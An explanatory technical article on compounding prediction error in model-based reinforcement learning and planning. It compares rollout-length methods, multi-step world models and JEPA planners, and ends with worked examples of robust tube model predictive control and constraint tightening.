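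This may be why MBPO worked best with short rollouts. Its agent keeps acting in the real environment, so if it overestimates an action, it will probably try that action and correct the estimate, which an offline agent can't do.

### Rollouts of several hundred steps

Ni and colleagues built an offline algorithm, NEUBAY, around this argument. It trains 100 networks and treats each as a possible version of the world. Every rollout uses one network from start to finish, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn to work out which version it is in and adapt. The policy is trained to do well on average over all the versions, without the usual penalty for uncertainty.

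They illustrate the difference with two slot machines. The recordings cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty will play that machine forever. An agent like NEUBAY's tries the unknown machine for a few rounds and then settles on whichever seems better. It loses a little if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is much better.

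NEUBAY's rollouts vary in length. Each starts from any point in the recordings and continues until the episode ends or the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Long rollouts also needed layer normalisation, which rescales the networks' internal signals and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In a test on HalfCheetah, predictions without it exploded after about ten steps. Layer normalisation prevents this but does not make the predictions accurate.

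Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task, and the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000. They then shortened the rollouts by lowering the level of disagreement at which rollouts stop. The table shows average scores, where 100 is roughly an expert's performance, and omits the robot-hand and maze tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

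| Rollout stops when disagreement exceeds | 12 D4RL movement datasets | 9 NeoRL movement datasets | 3 robot-hand datasets | 4 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the highest level in the data | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| the level of 99.9% of the data | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| the level of 99% of the data | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| the level of 90% of the data | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

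With the strictest limit, performance fell almost to zero on 16 datasets. The estimated values in those runs were far higher than the returns the agents earned, as expected from the argument about bootstrapping. Using 5 networks instead of 100 did less damage, lowering the D4RL movement average from 80.1 to 65.9.

These results show that an agent without conservatism needs long rollouts, but not that long rollouts without conservatism are the best approach overall. NEUBAY set new records on 7 of the 33 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. On average, however, the best conservative method beat it on the D4RL movement tasks (83.6 to 80.1) and on NeoRL (73.3 to 64.7). The best conservative model-based method also beat it on the robot-hand tasks (28.1 to 21.1) and in the mazes (64.9 to 28.8).

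NEUBAY's results depended heavily on the breadth of the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with fairly good behaviour and moderate variety, and on 5 of 11 with poor behaviour. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 with fairly good but narrow behaviour, because such data gives a model little information about anything else. On one of these narrow datasets, Hopper with medium-quality data, adding an uncertainty penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the mazes, where the robot bumps into walls and earns a reward only at the goal, penalties made the results worse.

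The comparison also somewhat overstates every method's performance. Ni and colleagues followed common practice and tuned two settings for each dataset, including the share of real data in training, by testing policies in the real environment. An offline agent isn't supposed to have access to that environment.

Long rollouts can also work alongside conservatism. MOReL, a method from 2020, used rollouts of up to 500 steps. Wherever its networks disagreed too much, it sent the agent to a dead-end state with a large penalty, so the agent never relied on a value estimate there. NEUBAY and MOReL treat uncertainty in opposite ways, but both avoid bootstrapping from states where the model is uncertain.

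### Learning where the model is wrong

A fixed rollout length treats all states alike. The delivery robot might be able to predict a hundred steps in a corridor it uses every day but barely one in a wing it has never entered. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) had their agent learn a different horizon for each state.

Their method treats model error as if it were a reward. Let W(s) be the one-step error in state s, averaged over the policy's actions. They proved that the error in an H-step value estimate is at most a constant times the discounted sum of W along the real trajectory. The constant depends on how steeply the estimated values change from state to state. Since the bound involves only real states, the agent can learn the sum from its recordings, with the same kind of update that it uses for an ordinary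 value function:

expected error over h steps = one-step error now + γ × expected error over h − 1 steps from the next state.

The agent then calculates a value estimate for every horizon from 0 up to a maximum and takes a weighted average, with each weight proportional to exp(−expected error/τ). A smaller τ penalizes error more. With τ = 0.01, a horizon with an expected error of 0.01 gets 37% of the weight of one with no expected error, and a horizon with an expected error of 0.05 gets less than 1%. Horizon 0 doesn't use the model, so its expected error is always zero, and the agent falls back on model-free learning where the model is bad.

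Xiao and colleagues tested this in a grid maze with four rooms, using a model that was perfect in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. The learned horizon dropped to zero in the fourth room. The agent using it learned faster than a model-free agent, while an agent with a fixed horizon of five steps failed to learn. In another test, they trained a model in an open space and then used it in mazes. The model predicted free movement well but did not account for walls, and the agent with adaptive horizons again did better than both the model-free and fixed-horizon agents.

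The method worked less well when the agent had to learn the model during the task. The model changed faster than the method could update its error estimates, and the method did no better than the baselines. Xiao and colleagues got it to work by training the model only on the half of each batch with the lowest expected errors, so that it became accurate on the easy parts of the task and was not trained on the rest. Among fixed horizons of 1, 3 and 5 steps, a single step was best in all of these tests.

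### Stopping when the networks disagree

An agent can also use ensemble disagreement to decide where to stop, without a separate error function. MACURA allows rollouts only within a region where disagreement is low. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, explain this with a bound on how much a policy's predicted return can exceed its real return. The bound depends on the length of the rollouts and on the model's worst error in the region where the agent uses it. Most methods keep the bound low by shortening every rollout, but MACURA shrinks the region instead, so rollouts can continue while disagreement stays low.

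According to Ni and colleagues, MACURA sets its limit on disagreement from the first step of the current rollouts. Those predictions start from real states, so their disagreement serves as a baseline. A rollout stops when its disagreement exceeds that of 95% of those first steps, or after ten steps at most. The ten-step cap is needed because small errors can add up even when every prediction passes the test.

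### A running total of lost information

Infoprop, from Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keeps track of this accumulation. It also corrects a flaw in ordinary ensemble rollouts. When a random network makes each prediction, the disagreement between networks acts as extra noise on top of the real randomness, and predicted trajectories spread out more than real ones do. At every step of a rollout, Infoprop does the following:

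1. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state.
2. Infoprop combines these into one estimate of the real distribution, giving more weight to networks that predict a smaller variance. Call the combined variance A, for aleatoric.
3. It measures how widely the networks' means are scattered around the combined mean. Call this variance E, for epistemic.
4. It draws a sample from a random network, as an ordinary rollout would. The sample's distance from the combined mean is partly real randomness and partly model error.
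5. It keeps the fraction K = A/(A + E) of that distance, as its best guess at the real part. The guess has a remaining variance of (1 − K)A, and Infoprop draws the next state from this narrower distribution.
6. It converts the remaining variance into bits of lost information and adds them to a running total.
7. It stops the rollout if this step lost too much information or if the total is too high.

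Suppose wheel slip makes the delivery robot's next position vary with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the networks' means differ with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Then A = 4, E = 1 and K = 0.8. If the sample lies 3 cm beyond the combined mean, Infoprop attributes 2.4 cm to slip, with a remaining standard deviation of about 0.9 cm. If the networks' means differed with a standard deviation of 4 cm instead, K would be 0.2. Infoprop would then attribute 0.6 cm to slip, and the remaining standard deviation would double to about 1.8 cm, so one more bit of information would be lost. In both cases, the predicted positions would have an overall standard deviation of 2 cm, as the real ones do. If the networks agreed perfectly, Infoprop would keep the whole sample and lose no information.

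Both limits are set from the losses of predictions on recorded data. The loss at a single step may not exceed the 99th percentile of those losses, and the running total may not exceed 100 times the 1st percentile. Infoprop applies the limits to each state variable separately and ends the rollout as soon as any variable exceeds either limit. Frauenknecht and colleagues used the same settings for all their tasks, whereas MBPO needed a schedule for each one.

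In a comparison of rollouts on Hopper after 120,000 real steps, MBPO's predictions were widely scattered after 11 steps. MACURA's predictions were better, but its rollouts ended at 10 steps. Infoprop's predictions stayed close to the real distribution for up to 100 steps. An agent trained with Infoprop clearly outperformed MBPO and did as well as MACURA or better on several tasks.

Better rollouts did not always produce better policies, though, and they can expose weaknesses in the rest of the algorithm. On Humanoid, learning with Infoprop was unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the value function overfits and loses its ability to learn. They add that long rollouts can rapidly change the mix of data it trains on. On Ant, rollouts became shorter during training, perhaps because the model had overfitted to its earliest data.

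### Eleven minutes on a real robot

*Learning to Race in Minutes* (Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) used Infoprop to train a real robot, the Mini Wheelbot, without a hand-built simulator. The Mini Wheelbot is a small unicycle that has to balance while it drives. It can't steer directly, and its turns depend on gyroscopic effects and on the wheel's contact with the ground. The policy controlled the motor torques, and its task was to drive around a fixed track as fast as possible.

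Training began with one minute of data from a person driving the robot by joystick, while an approximate model predictive controller kept it upright. After that, the policy drove. Data from its driving went to a computing cluster, which retrained the model, improved the policy on many parallel rollouts and sent the new policy back to the robot. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and reached its best performance after eleven. It averaged 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.15 for the joystick-driven controller, and completed more than three times as many laps. It also learned to take fast corners by slipping, and slipping is hard to reproduce in a physics simulator.

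The experiment shows that rollouts from a learned model can be good enough to train a fast, unstable robot in minutes. It is weaker evidence about how this approach compares with MPC, because the baseline controller was not designed for racing. Subhasish and colleagues describe a single training run and did not repeat it with shorter rollouts, so it is unclear how much rollout length contributed. The model's task was also easier than it might seem, because it predicted only the robot's own motion, and the software calculated the robot's position relative to the track from the known layout.

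Infoprop's developers see wider uses for rollouts that end when they become unreliable, and have already built safety filters on them.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

All the rules based on disagreement assume that a model's errors show up as differences between its networks, which is often true. In Ni and colleagues' HalfCheetah test, the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.80, where 1 would mean that they always rise together.

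The assumption fails when the networks share a bias, which Infoprop's derivation explicitly treats as negligible. Suppose every network predicts that the delivery robot will move 50 cm when it moves 48. The networks agree, so E = 0 and K = 1, and Infoprop records no lost information. After fifty such steps, the predicted position is off by a metre and the running total is still zero. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* states that disagreement indicates error only if the model has enough capacity to represent the real dynamics.

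Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a further problem in the kind of model that Dreamer agents use, which compresses camera images into an internal state and makes its predictions there. Disagreement reflected uncertainty about individual steps but did not reliably reflect the error that had built up over a long rollout. The rollouts tended to drift towards internal states that were common in the training data, where disagreement fell even as the predictions moved further from what really happened. A rollout that started in the robot's unfamiliar wing could turn into a confident prediction of the usual corridor, and a rule based on disagreement would let it continue.

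Xiao and colleagues' error function would detect the two-centimetre bias, because it compares predictions with recorded outcomes rather than with one another. It has no outcomes to use in places the robot has never been, where disagreement between predictions is most useful, so an agent could reasonably stop a rollout when either measure is high. Both measures would miss some errors, such as the model's failure to represent grip when the robot has only driven on dry floors.

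## Predicting several steps at once and planning in coarser detail

Ending a rollout early limits the error that builds up from chained predictions, but it also limits how far ahead the agent looks. The agent can instead chain fewer predictions, each covering more time. To predict its position in ten seconds, the delivery robot must run its half-second model twenty times, and nineteen of those predictions start from a predicted state. A model that covered five seconds at a time would need two predictions, and one that covered all ten seconds would never take its own output as input.

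### Jumping straight to a later state

Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained a separate function for each number of steps from 1 to H. The function for h steps takes the current state and a sequence of h actions, and predicts the state after the last action. The policy needs the states in between to choose its actions, so the agent predicts one step ahead and uses the result to choose the second action, then goes back to the real starting state and predicts two steps ahead, and so on. A bad intermediate prediction can still lead to a bad choice of action, but it never becomes an input to the model.

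In the paper's bound on the value error, a one-step model's error at step h counts H − h times because it can affect every later reward, whereas each of the direct model's errors counts once. For H = 8, this reduces the multiplier on the main error term from 28 to 7. The comparison assumes the model fits its training data equally well at every length, which is optimistic because longer jumps are usually harder to learn.

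The method needs no new recordings, since any h consecutive steps in a log make a training example. But the examples have more action sequences to cover. With two possible actions, there are 256 eight-step sequences. Learning H functions also takes H times as much computation, though the total running time was always less than double. On three simple control tasks with H = 8, agents that used the direct model to train their value functions did at least as well, averaged over 100 runs, as those with a one-step model.

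*Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate functions with one network, DPWM, trained on jumps of up to 100 steps. DPWM compresses the whole action sequence into a single vector, combines this with the starting state, and predicts the final state in one pass. Training penalises only the error in that final state. On a simulated running cheetah, DPWM's squared error after 100 steps was 0.45, compared with 25.6 for ADM, an earlier model trained on jumps of up to three steps, and 11.0 for MoSim, a one-step model with built-in physics. At one step, the three models' errors were between 0.19 and 0.28.

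Most of this gain seems to come from the training target. Li and colleagues retrained ADM, which processes actions one after another, on jumps of up to 100 steps and compared the models on a simulated humanoid:

| Steps ahead | ADM, trained on up to 3 steps | ADM, trained on up to 100 steps | DPWM, trained on up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
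| 100 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Training ADM for distant accuracy more than doubled its one-step error. Li and colleagues accept that direct prediction "relocates" the difficulty, because the model avoids the recursive error bound but has to learn a more complicated function. The expert's behaviour was also too uniform, so they inserted short bursts of random actions into the expert recordings to vary the data.

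The paper did not test DPWM in planning, where intermediate states also matter because a robot can hit something on its way to the right place. DPWM can predict each intermediate state with a separate query, but the predictions may not form a possible trajectory.

### Training a one-step model on longer rollouts

A smaller change is to keep the one-step model, which any planner can use, and train it on its errors over several steps. *Multi-timestep Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that runs the model on its own outputs during training and minimises a weighted sum of the errors at each step. This needs no extra data but takes more computation, because the training algorithm has to trace each error back through all the earlier predictions.

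Training on the two-step error alone made one-step predictions worse. Weighting the errors so that later steps counted exponentially less worked best. In the ten-step version, each weight was 0.3 times the one before, so the first three steps made up 97% of the total weight.

On a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, this greatly improved long-range predictions, but the policies trained inside the model hardly benefited. With recordings from a half-trained policy, the ten-step version raised the average return from 813 to 842, which is within the margin of error for three runs. With recordings of random actions, it lowered the return from 309 to 208. Agents that kept collecting data showed no significant gain.

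The best number of steps to train on depends on the task. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied JEPA models, which compress images into vectors called latent states and predict the next latent state instead of the next image. LeWorldModel is a JEPA model. Training on two steps gave the best planning results in simulation, while six steps worked best on recordings from real robot arms.

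Their explanation is that training on longer rollouts raises the one-step error e but lowers L, the factor by which the model multiplies existing errors at each step. Suppose it doubles e from 0.01 to 0.02 and reduces L from 1.1 to 1. The largest possible error then rises from 0.06 to 0.10 after five steps, but falls from 0.98 to 0.50 after 25. If errors grew faster on the real robot data, a lower L would have helped more there.

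*CARE-WM* (2026) exposes the model to its own predictions during training without making it predict any further ahead. This and a change to how the model learns its latent states raised average planning success above LeWorldModel's on all five control tasks tested.

### Jumps of different lengths in one plan

LeWorldModel groups actions into blocks of five steps and chains five predictions to cover a 25-step plan. In *Beyond the Next Step*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a variant, VLWM, that takes the current latent state and one to five blocks of actions, and predicts the latent state after the last block. Training has five stages. The first uses only single-block predictions, and each later stage adds predictions that are one block longer. VLWM trains on the same recordings as LeWorldModel, with the same number of passes through them. A planner can then cover 25 steps with one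 prediction, or with a long prediction followed by shorter ones.

With goals 100 frames away, success rose from 36% to 68% in TwoRoom, the task with the door, and from 8% to 12% in PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. These figures use whichever way of dividing up the plan worked best for each task and distance. Choosing the best division each time raised success by an average of 13 percentage points across all twelve combinations of task and distance. The best single rule, which uses long jumps first and never more than three blocks at once, raised it by 9 points. That is still substantial, but it rests on one training run per task. Every plan covered 25 steps, so the agent reached distant goals more often without looking further ahead. The gain must come from better predictions or more informative latent states.

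Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, predict the states after one, two, three, four and five blocks in parallel, each directly from the current real state. Training compares all five predictions with the recordings. Their tests on four tasks separate the effects of the different changes:

| Model | Average success |
|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 85.8% |
| LeWorldModel with one 25-step jump | 71.0% |
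| LeWorldModel trained on its errors over several steps | 79.0% |
| Fast LeWorldModel without intermediate targets | 84.5% |
| Fast LeWorldModel | 90.5% |

Simply making the jump longer hurt performance a lot. So did training the recursive model on several steps, which fits Terver and colleagues' finding that training on more than two steps hurt performance in simulation. Over seven random seeds, Fast LeWorldModel raised average success from 81.2% to 85.7%. It also cut the time spent running the model from 19.7 to 4.1 seconds over the whole test, and total planning time from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds.

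If a model can make jumps of different lengths, its predictions of the same state can also be checked against each other. Gao and Xu predicted the end of each plan twice, once in a single 25-step jump and once through an intermediate state after ten steps, then penalised plans for which the two results differed. This raised success to 92.0% but required more computation. Like ensemble disagreement, the check would miss an error that both predictions share.

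### Design choices that affect planning

Terver and colleagues also varied the other parts of a JEPA planner one at a time. Their models predict the latent states of a pretrained image network, which stays fixed during training. The best settings differed between simulated navigation and real robot arms:

| Design choice | Simulated navigation | Real robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the training loss | 2 | 6 |
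| Past frames used in training | 3 | 5 |
| Layers in the predictor | 6 | 12 |
| Image network | small DINOv2 | large DINOv3 |

Models given only one frame did much worse than those given two, because a single image does not show velocity. But longer histories need longer recordings, and only 86% of the robot videos were long enough for a 14-frame history. Larger models helped on real robot data but not in simulation. Adding measurements of the robot's position helped consistently where this could be tested. Without them, a simulated arm would get close to its target and then oscillate around it, because the last few centimetres of movement barely changed the image.

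The search method also mattered, and the cross-entropy method was the best overall. Gradient descent, which adjusts a plan in whatever direction improves its score, worked well when the arm could move straight towards its goal, but often got stuck in navigation tasks. With the best settings combined, the success rate on a task of getting past a wall was 78.8%, compared with 64.1% for DINO-WM, an earlier model. The maze task showed a smaller gain, from 81.6% to 83.9%.

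Terver and colleagues warn that even models that predict long action sequences faithfully do not always plan well. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance in JEPA World Models*, Cheung (2026) found that the first epoch of extra training cut one-step error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 percentage points. Over the next fifteen checkpoints, the error fell by a further 15% but had almost no correlation with planning success (−0.010). In TwoRoom, one-step error fell by 93%, while planning success fell by 0.7 points.

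### How the planner scores its plans

A planner can fail even with a good model if it scores plans badly. Maes and colleagues score each plan by the distance between its last predicted latent state and the goal. Suppose the delivery robot's goal is ten steps away, and the robot plans 25 steps, carries out the first five and then replans. Waiting for fifteen steps and then driving to the goal gets the same score as driving there at once and then waiting. If the robot chooses to wait first every time it replans, it will never move, even though every prediction is correct.

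*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) found that this mismatch can make a usable model look bad. The paper tested models like LeWorldModel with planners that carry out only the first part of each plan. Scoring the predicted state at the end of that first part repaired performance on PushT and TwoRoom. Adding up a score over all the steps substantially repaired it on a broader set of standard tasks.

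Better timing was not enough for deceptive navigation, where the agent may have to move away from the goal to reach it. This happens when the goal is behind a wall and the door is at the far end of the room. On a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the best score based on latent distance or a learned value estimate led to success in only 26.5% of cases. Giving the agent waypoints, with a local controller to reach each one, raised this to between 78.8% and 92.7%. Retrieving the nearest match from the recordings was also a strong baseline, so the waypoint results may come more from the recordings than from the world model.

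Scoring might also explain why Singh's most accurate checkpoints overshot distant goals. He suggests that an accurate model distinguishes more sharply between plans, which pushes the search towards extreme actions, and that a score based on the last state does not penalise these until the plan ends. However, both overshooting checkpoints used three past frames and the more cautious one used only one, so the longer history could be the cause instead.

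### A detailed near future and a coarse far one

One source of waypoints is a second, coarser model. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a high-level model to set intermediate goals for a low-level one. Du and colleagues object that the agent may not be able to reach the goals it sets this way. Another option is to put both levels of detail into a single plan, so that the coarse part has to start where the detailed part ends.

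Brüdigam, Prader and colleagues (2021), in *Model Predictive Control with Models of Different Granularity and a Non-uniformly Spaced Prediction Horizon*, did this for a simulated robot driving 20 metres past two obstacles. The plan has two parts:

- The first two seconds use ten steps of 0.2 seconds. The detailed model tracks position and speed, and the controller chooses forces, so the robot takes time to speed up or slow down.
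- The next 1.2 seconds use three steps of 0.4 seconds. The coarse model tracks only position, and the controller chooses speeds directly, as if the robot could change speed instantly.

The first obstacle is a circle centred slightly below the robot's straight path, so passing above it looks shorter. But a long ellipse behind the circle blocks much of the upper side. A controller with only the two-second detailed plan went above and had to take the longer way round, for a total cost of 5,900. The controller with the coarse extension went below, for a total cost of 5,600, but its average computing time per decision was 0.41 seconds rather than 0.27. Using 0.2-second steps in the coarse part as well gave the same cost but took about 0.61 seconds.

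Brüdigam and colleagues attribute the better route to the longer horizon, but in their own comparison, a fully detailed plan of 16 steps also covers 3.2 seconds and still had a cost of 5,900. The coarse model can change speed instantly, which may have made the lower route easier to find. They do say the benefit depends heavily on the scenario.

Safety in this scheme comes entirely from the detailed part of the plan, which must end with the robot at a standstill in a permitted position. At the next decision, the robot can reuse the rest of the detailed plan and add one more step of standing still, so a safe plan now guarantees a safe plan at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility. The stopping condition can't go at the end of the whole plan, as it usually would, because a plan with 0.4-second steps no longer lines up after the robot has moved on by 0.2 seconds. The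 proof assumes that the detailed model is exact and that every stopping state has a valid coarse continuation, and it does not show stability.

Extending the plan in coarser detail could help the delivery robot choose between corridors several minutes ahead. On the ramp, the detailed part of the plan would still have to cover the eight seconds the loaded robot needs to stop.

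## How robust model predictive control keeps constraints satisfied

A robot that always plans to a standstill will not hit the door at the bottom of the ramp, but it needs long plans. A much shorter plan can be just as safe if it ends in the right kind of state. Robust model predictive control, a branch of control theory, specifies which end states are good enough and how much room a plan must leave for prediction errors. Meeting these requirements guarantees that the system stays within its constraints, the limits that must hold at every step. Performance bounds for certainty-equivalence control don't provide this guarantee.

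### Collision-free plans that lead to a collision

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a wall 32 metres away. It can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres to stop. Every second, its planner plans two seconds ahead, and it brakes only if it can't find a collision-free plan without braking.

| Time | Gap to the wall | Distance needed to stop | What the two-second plan shows |
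|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 32 m | 25 m | cruising ends 12 m from the wall |
| 1 s | 22 m | 25 m | cruising ends 2 m from the wall |
| 2 s | 12 m | 25 m | even full braking would cover 16 m |

After one second the car can no longer stop in time, but the planner can still find a collision-free plan. A second later no such plan exists, and the car then hits the wall at about 7 metres per second despite full braking. As on the ramp, the predictions were correct but did not reach far enough ahead, and the planning problem allowed a plan to end in a state with no safe continuation.

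### Restricting where a plan may end

At speed v, the car needs v²/4 metres to stop. The planner can therefore require every plan to end in a state where

v²/4 ≤ remaining gap.

The states that meet this condition form the terminal set, and full braking is the backup controller that keeps the car safe from there. Cruising for two seconds now fails, because it ends with a gap of 12 metres and a stopping distance of 25 metres. Cruising for one second and then braking also fails, with a gap of 13 metres and a stopping distance of 16 metres. The car has to brake at 0.56 metres per second squared or more in the first second. The plan still covers only two seconds, although stopping takes five.

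The condition works because full braking preserves it. One second of full braking from speed v shortens the gap by v − 1 metres. It also shortens the stopping distance by the same amount, from v²/4 to (v − 2)²/4. A set of states is called control invariant if, from every state in the set, some permitted action keeps the system inside it.

Fink (2021) shows in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* that this is enough for recursive feasibility when the model is exact. As in Brüdigam and colleagues' scheme, the planner can always reuse the rest of its last plan and add one step of the backup controller, so it never runs out of safe plans.

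Fink adds that a large terminal set is better, because a small one leaves fewer states from which a plan exists. If the car had to end every two-second plan at a standstill, it could only start from 4 metres per second or less. For the loaded delivery robot, which needs eight metres to stop from two metres per second, the larger terminal set contains every state in which the stopping distance, 2v², is no more than the remaining gap. This formula replaces most of the sixteen chained predictions, but it is only as accurate as the braking rate it assumes.

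A controller can omit the terminal set if its plan is long enough. If the car never exceeds 10 metres per second, a six-second plan is enough. After the first second, the remaining five seconds are long enough for a full stop, so if they contain no collision, the car must still be able to stop. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann (2014), in *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, proved results of this kind for exact models. The required horizon grows as the starting state gets closer to the edge of the region where the system can stay safe, because recovery from there can take arbitrarily long. The paper avoids terminal sets because they can be hard to construct and may considerably reduce the range of states in which the controller works.

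### When the next state is not the predicted one

Fink's proof relies on the car arriving exactly where the plan predicted. With an imperfect model, the car arrives somewhere else, perhaps just past the last point from which it could stop in time.

Even tiny errors can destabilize a system under model predictive control. The textbook *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017) describes a two-variable system that a planner can bring to rest in two steps. The first step sets one variable to exactly zero, and the second brings the system to rest only if that variable is zero. If a disturbance, however small, keeps that variable from reaching zero, the planner repeats the first step forever and the other variable grows without limit. For linear systems whose limits are linear inequalities, a theorem shows that small enough disturbances do not destroy stability, but it doesn't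 specify how small. Raković (2016), in *Robust Model Predictive Control*, concludes that engineers should design for robustness rather than hope a controller will happen to be robust.

### Building a tube

Tube MPC is the best-known way to do this, and a system with one state variable is enough to show how it works:

x′ = 1.2x + u + w.

Here x is the current state, x′ the next one, u the action and w an unpredictable disturbance of at most 0.1 in either direction. Without control, any deviation from zero grows by 20% per step. The state must stay between −1 and 1, and the action between −0.5 and 0.5.

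The planner ignores the disturbance and predicts a state z from a planned action v, using z′ = 1.2z + v. If the controller carries out the planned actions unchanged, the error e = x − z follows e′ = 1.2e + w. This is the same recursion as for rollout error, with a stretch factor of 1.2. After k steps, the error can reach 0.5(1.2^k − 1).

Now suppose the controller also corrects for the error as it goes along, using

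u = v − 0.7(x − z).

The correction subtracts 0.7e from 1.2e, so the error then follows e′ = 0.5e + w. After k steps, the error is at most 0.2(1 − 0.5^k).

| Steps ahead | Largest error without feedback | Largest error with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.99 | just under 0.20 |
| 7 | 1.29 | just under 0.20 |
| 50 | about 4,550 | just under 0.20 |

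Without feedback, no plan of seven steps or more can guarantee that x stays within its limits, even if it predicts x = 0 throughout. Feedback keeps the true state within 0.2 of the planned state, however long the plan is. This band around the plan is called the tube. Because its width is bounded, prediction error doesn't limit the planning horizon.

Ordinary MPC also responds to errors by replanning at every step, but each plan is a fixed list of actions, so a worst-case prediction must assume that errors go uncorrected. Rawlings and colleagues illustrate the difference with the system x′ = x + u + w, where the disturbance w lies between −1 and 1. With a fixed list of actions, the two most extreme trajectories are 2N apart after N steps. With feedback, the distance between them levels off at about 3.24, even though the feedback was designed without accounting for disturbances.

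Ideally, the planner would choose the best response to every possible disturbance, but the number of disturbance sequences grows too quickly with the length of the plan. With two extreme disturbances per step, a 20-step plan has over a million sequences. Tube MPC fixes the feedback in advance and optimises only the planned actions, so it takes about as much computation as ordinary MPC.

### Tightening the limits

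The plan must leave room for the tube. The true state can be up to 0.2 away from the planned one, so the planned state must stay within 0.8 of zero instead of 1. The feedback can use up to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 of the action limit of 0.5, so the planned action must stay within 0.36. Control engineers call this constraint tightening.

The plan also needs a terminal set. If the backup controller is v = −0.7z, it stays within the tightened limit of 0.36 as long as z is between −0.51 and 0.51. It also halves z at every step, so z stays in this range. The range therefore serves as the terminal set, and every plan must end in it.

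With a longer horizon, a plan exists for more starting states. The backup controller alone can handle any x up to 0.71. Planning one step before it takes over raises the limit to about 0.93, and planning two steps raises it to 1, which covers the full range. More than two steps may still improve performance, but they aren't needed for safety.

With several state variables, the exact tube is usually too hard to compute. Rawlings and colleagues instead add up the effects of the disturbances over the first few steps, then enlarge the result enough to cover all the later ones. In their example with two state variables, using three steps gave a valid tube that was too wide to leave room for a plan, so the estimate needed at least four.

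### Why the planner never runs out of plans

The proof of recursive feasibility adapts the one for exact models. Suppose the planner has a valid plan with states z₀, z₁, …, z_N and actions v₀, …, v_(N−1). All of them satisfy the tightened limits, z_N is in the terminal set, and the true state x is within 0.2 of z₀. The controller applies u = v₀ − 0.7(x − z₀), and one step later:

1. The new true state differs from z₁ by 0.5(x − z₀) + w. This is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the true state is still inside the tube.
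2. The rest of the old plan, from z₁ to z_N, still satisfies the tightened limits, because none of its states or actions have changed.
3. The backup controller adds the action −0.7z_N, which is at most 0.36 because z_N is within 0.51 of zero.
4. This action leads to the state 0.5z_N, which is again in the terminal set.

The shifted plan is therefore valid, and the same argument applies at every later step. The true state never exceeds 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the action never exceeds 0.36 + 0.14 = 0.5. The planner can still look for a better plan. In the version that Raković and Mayne (2005) describe in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, it can also choose a new z₀ at every step, as long as x stays inside the tube around z₀.

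The shifted plan can also be used to prove stability. Suppose each step has cost z² + v², and the last state, z_N, has terminal cost 2z_N². Extending the plan by one backup step adds 1.49z_N² and reduces the terminal cost from 2z_N² to 0.5z_N², so the total does not increase. Dropping the first step removes z₀² + v₀². The cost of the best plan therefore falls by at least that much at every step. Since it can't fall below zero, the planned state must approach zero, and the true state ends up within 0.2 of zero. The disturbance prevents any stronger result with this feedback.

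Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, proved recursive feasibility for a controller that starts every plan from the measured state. The tube therefore starts with zero width and grows to 0.1 after one step and 0.15 after two, so the limits on the planned state are 1 now, 0.9 one step ahead, 0.85 two steps ahead and so on. A new measurement that differs from the prediction by 0.1 shifts the rest of the old plan by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025, as the feedback takes effect. Each planned state is also one step closer by then, which loosens its limit by the same amount, so the shifted plan still satisfies the limits. Rawlings and colleagues note that looser limits on the early steps also make more starting states feasible.

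### An error in the model

So far the model has been exact except for the disturbance. Suppose instead that the true coefficient could be anywhere between 1.15 and 1.25, while the planner still uses 1.2. The model is then wrong by at most 0.05 times x, which adds at most 0.05 to the error at each step because x is at most 1. Aswani and colleagues treat any model error as part of the disturbance.

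| Quantity | Exact coefficient | Coefficient off by up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest new error per step | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Largest distance between true and planned state | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Limit on the planned state | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Limit on the planned action | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Limit on the last planned state | 0.51 | 0.41 |

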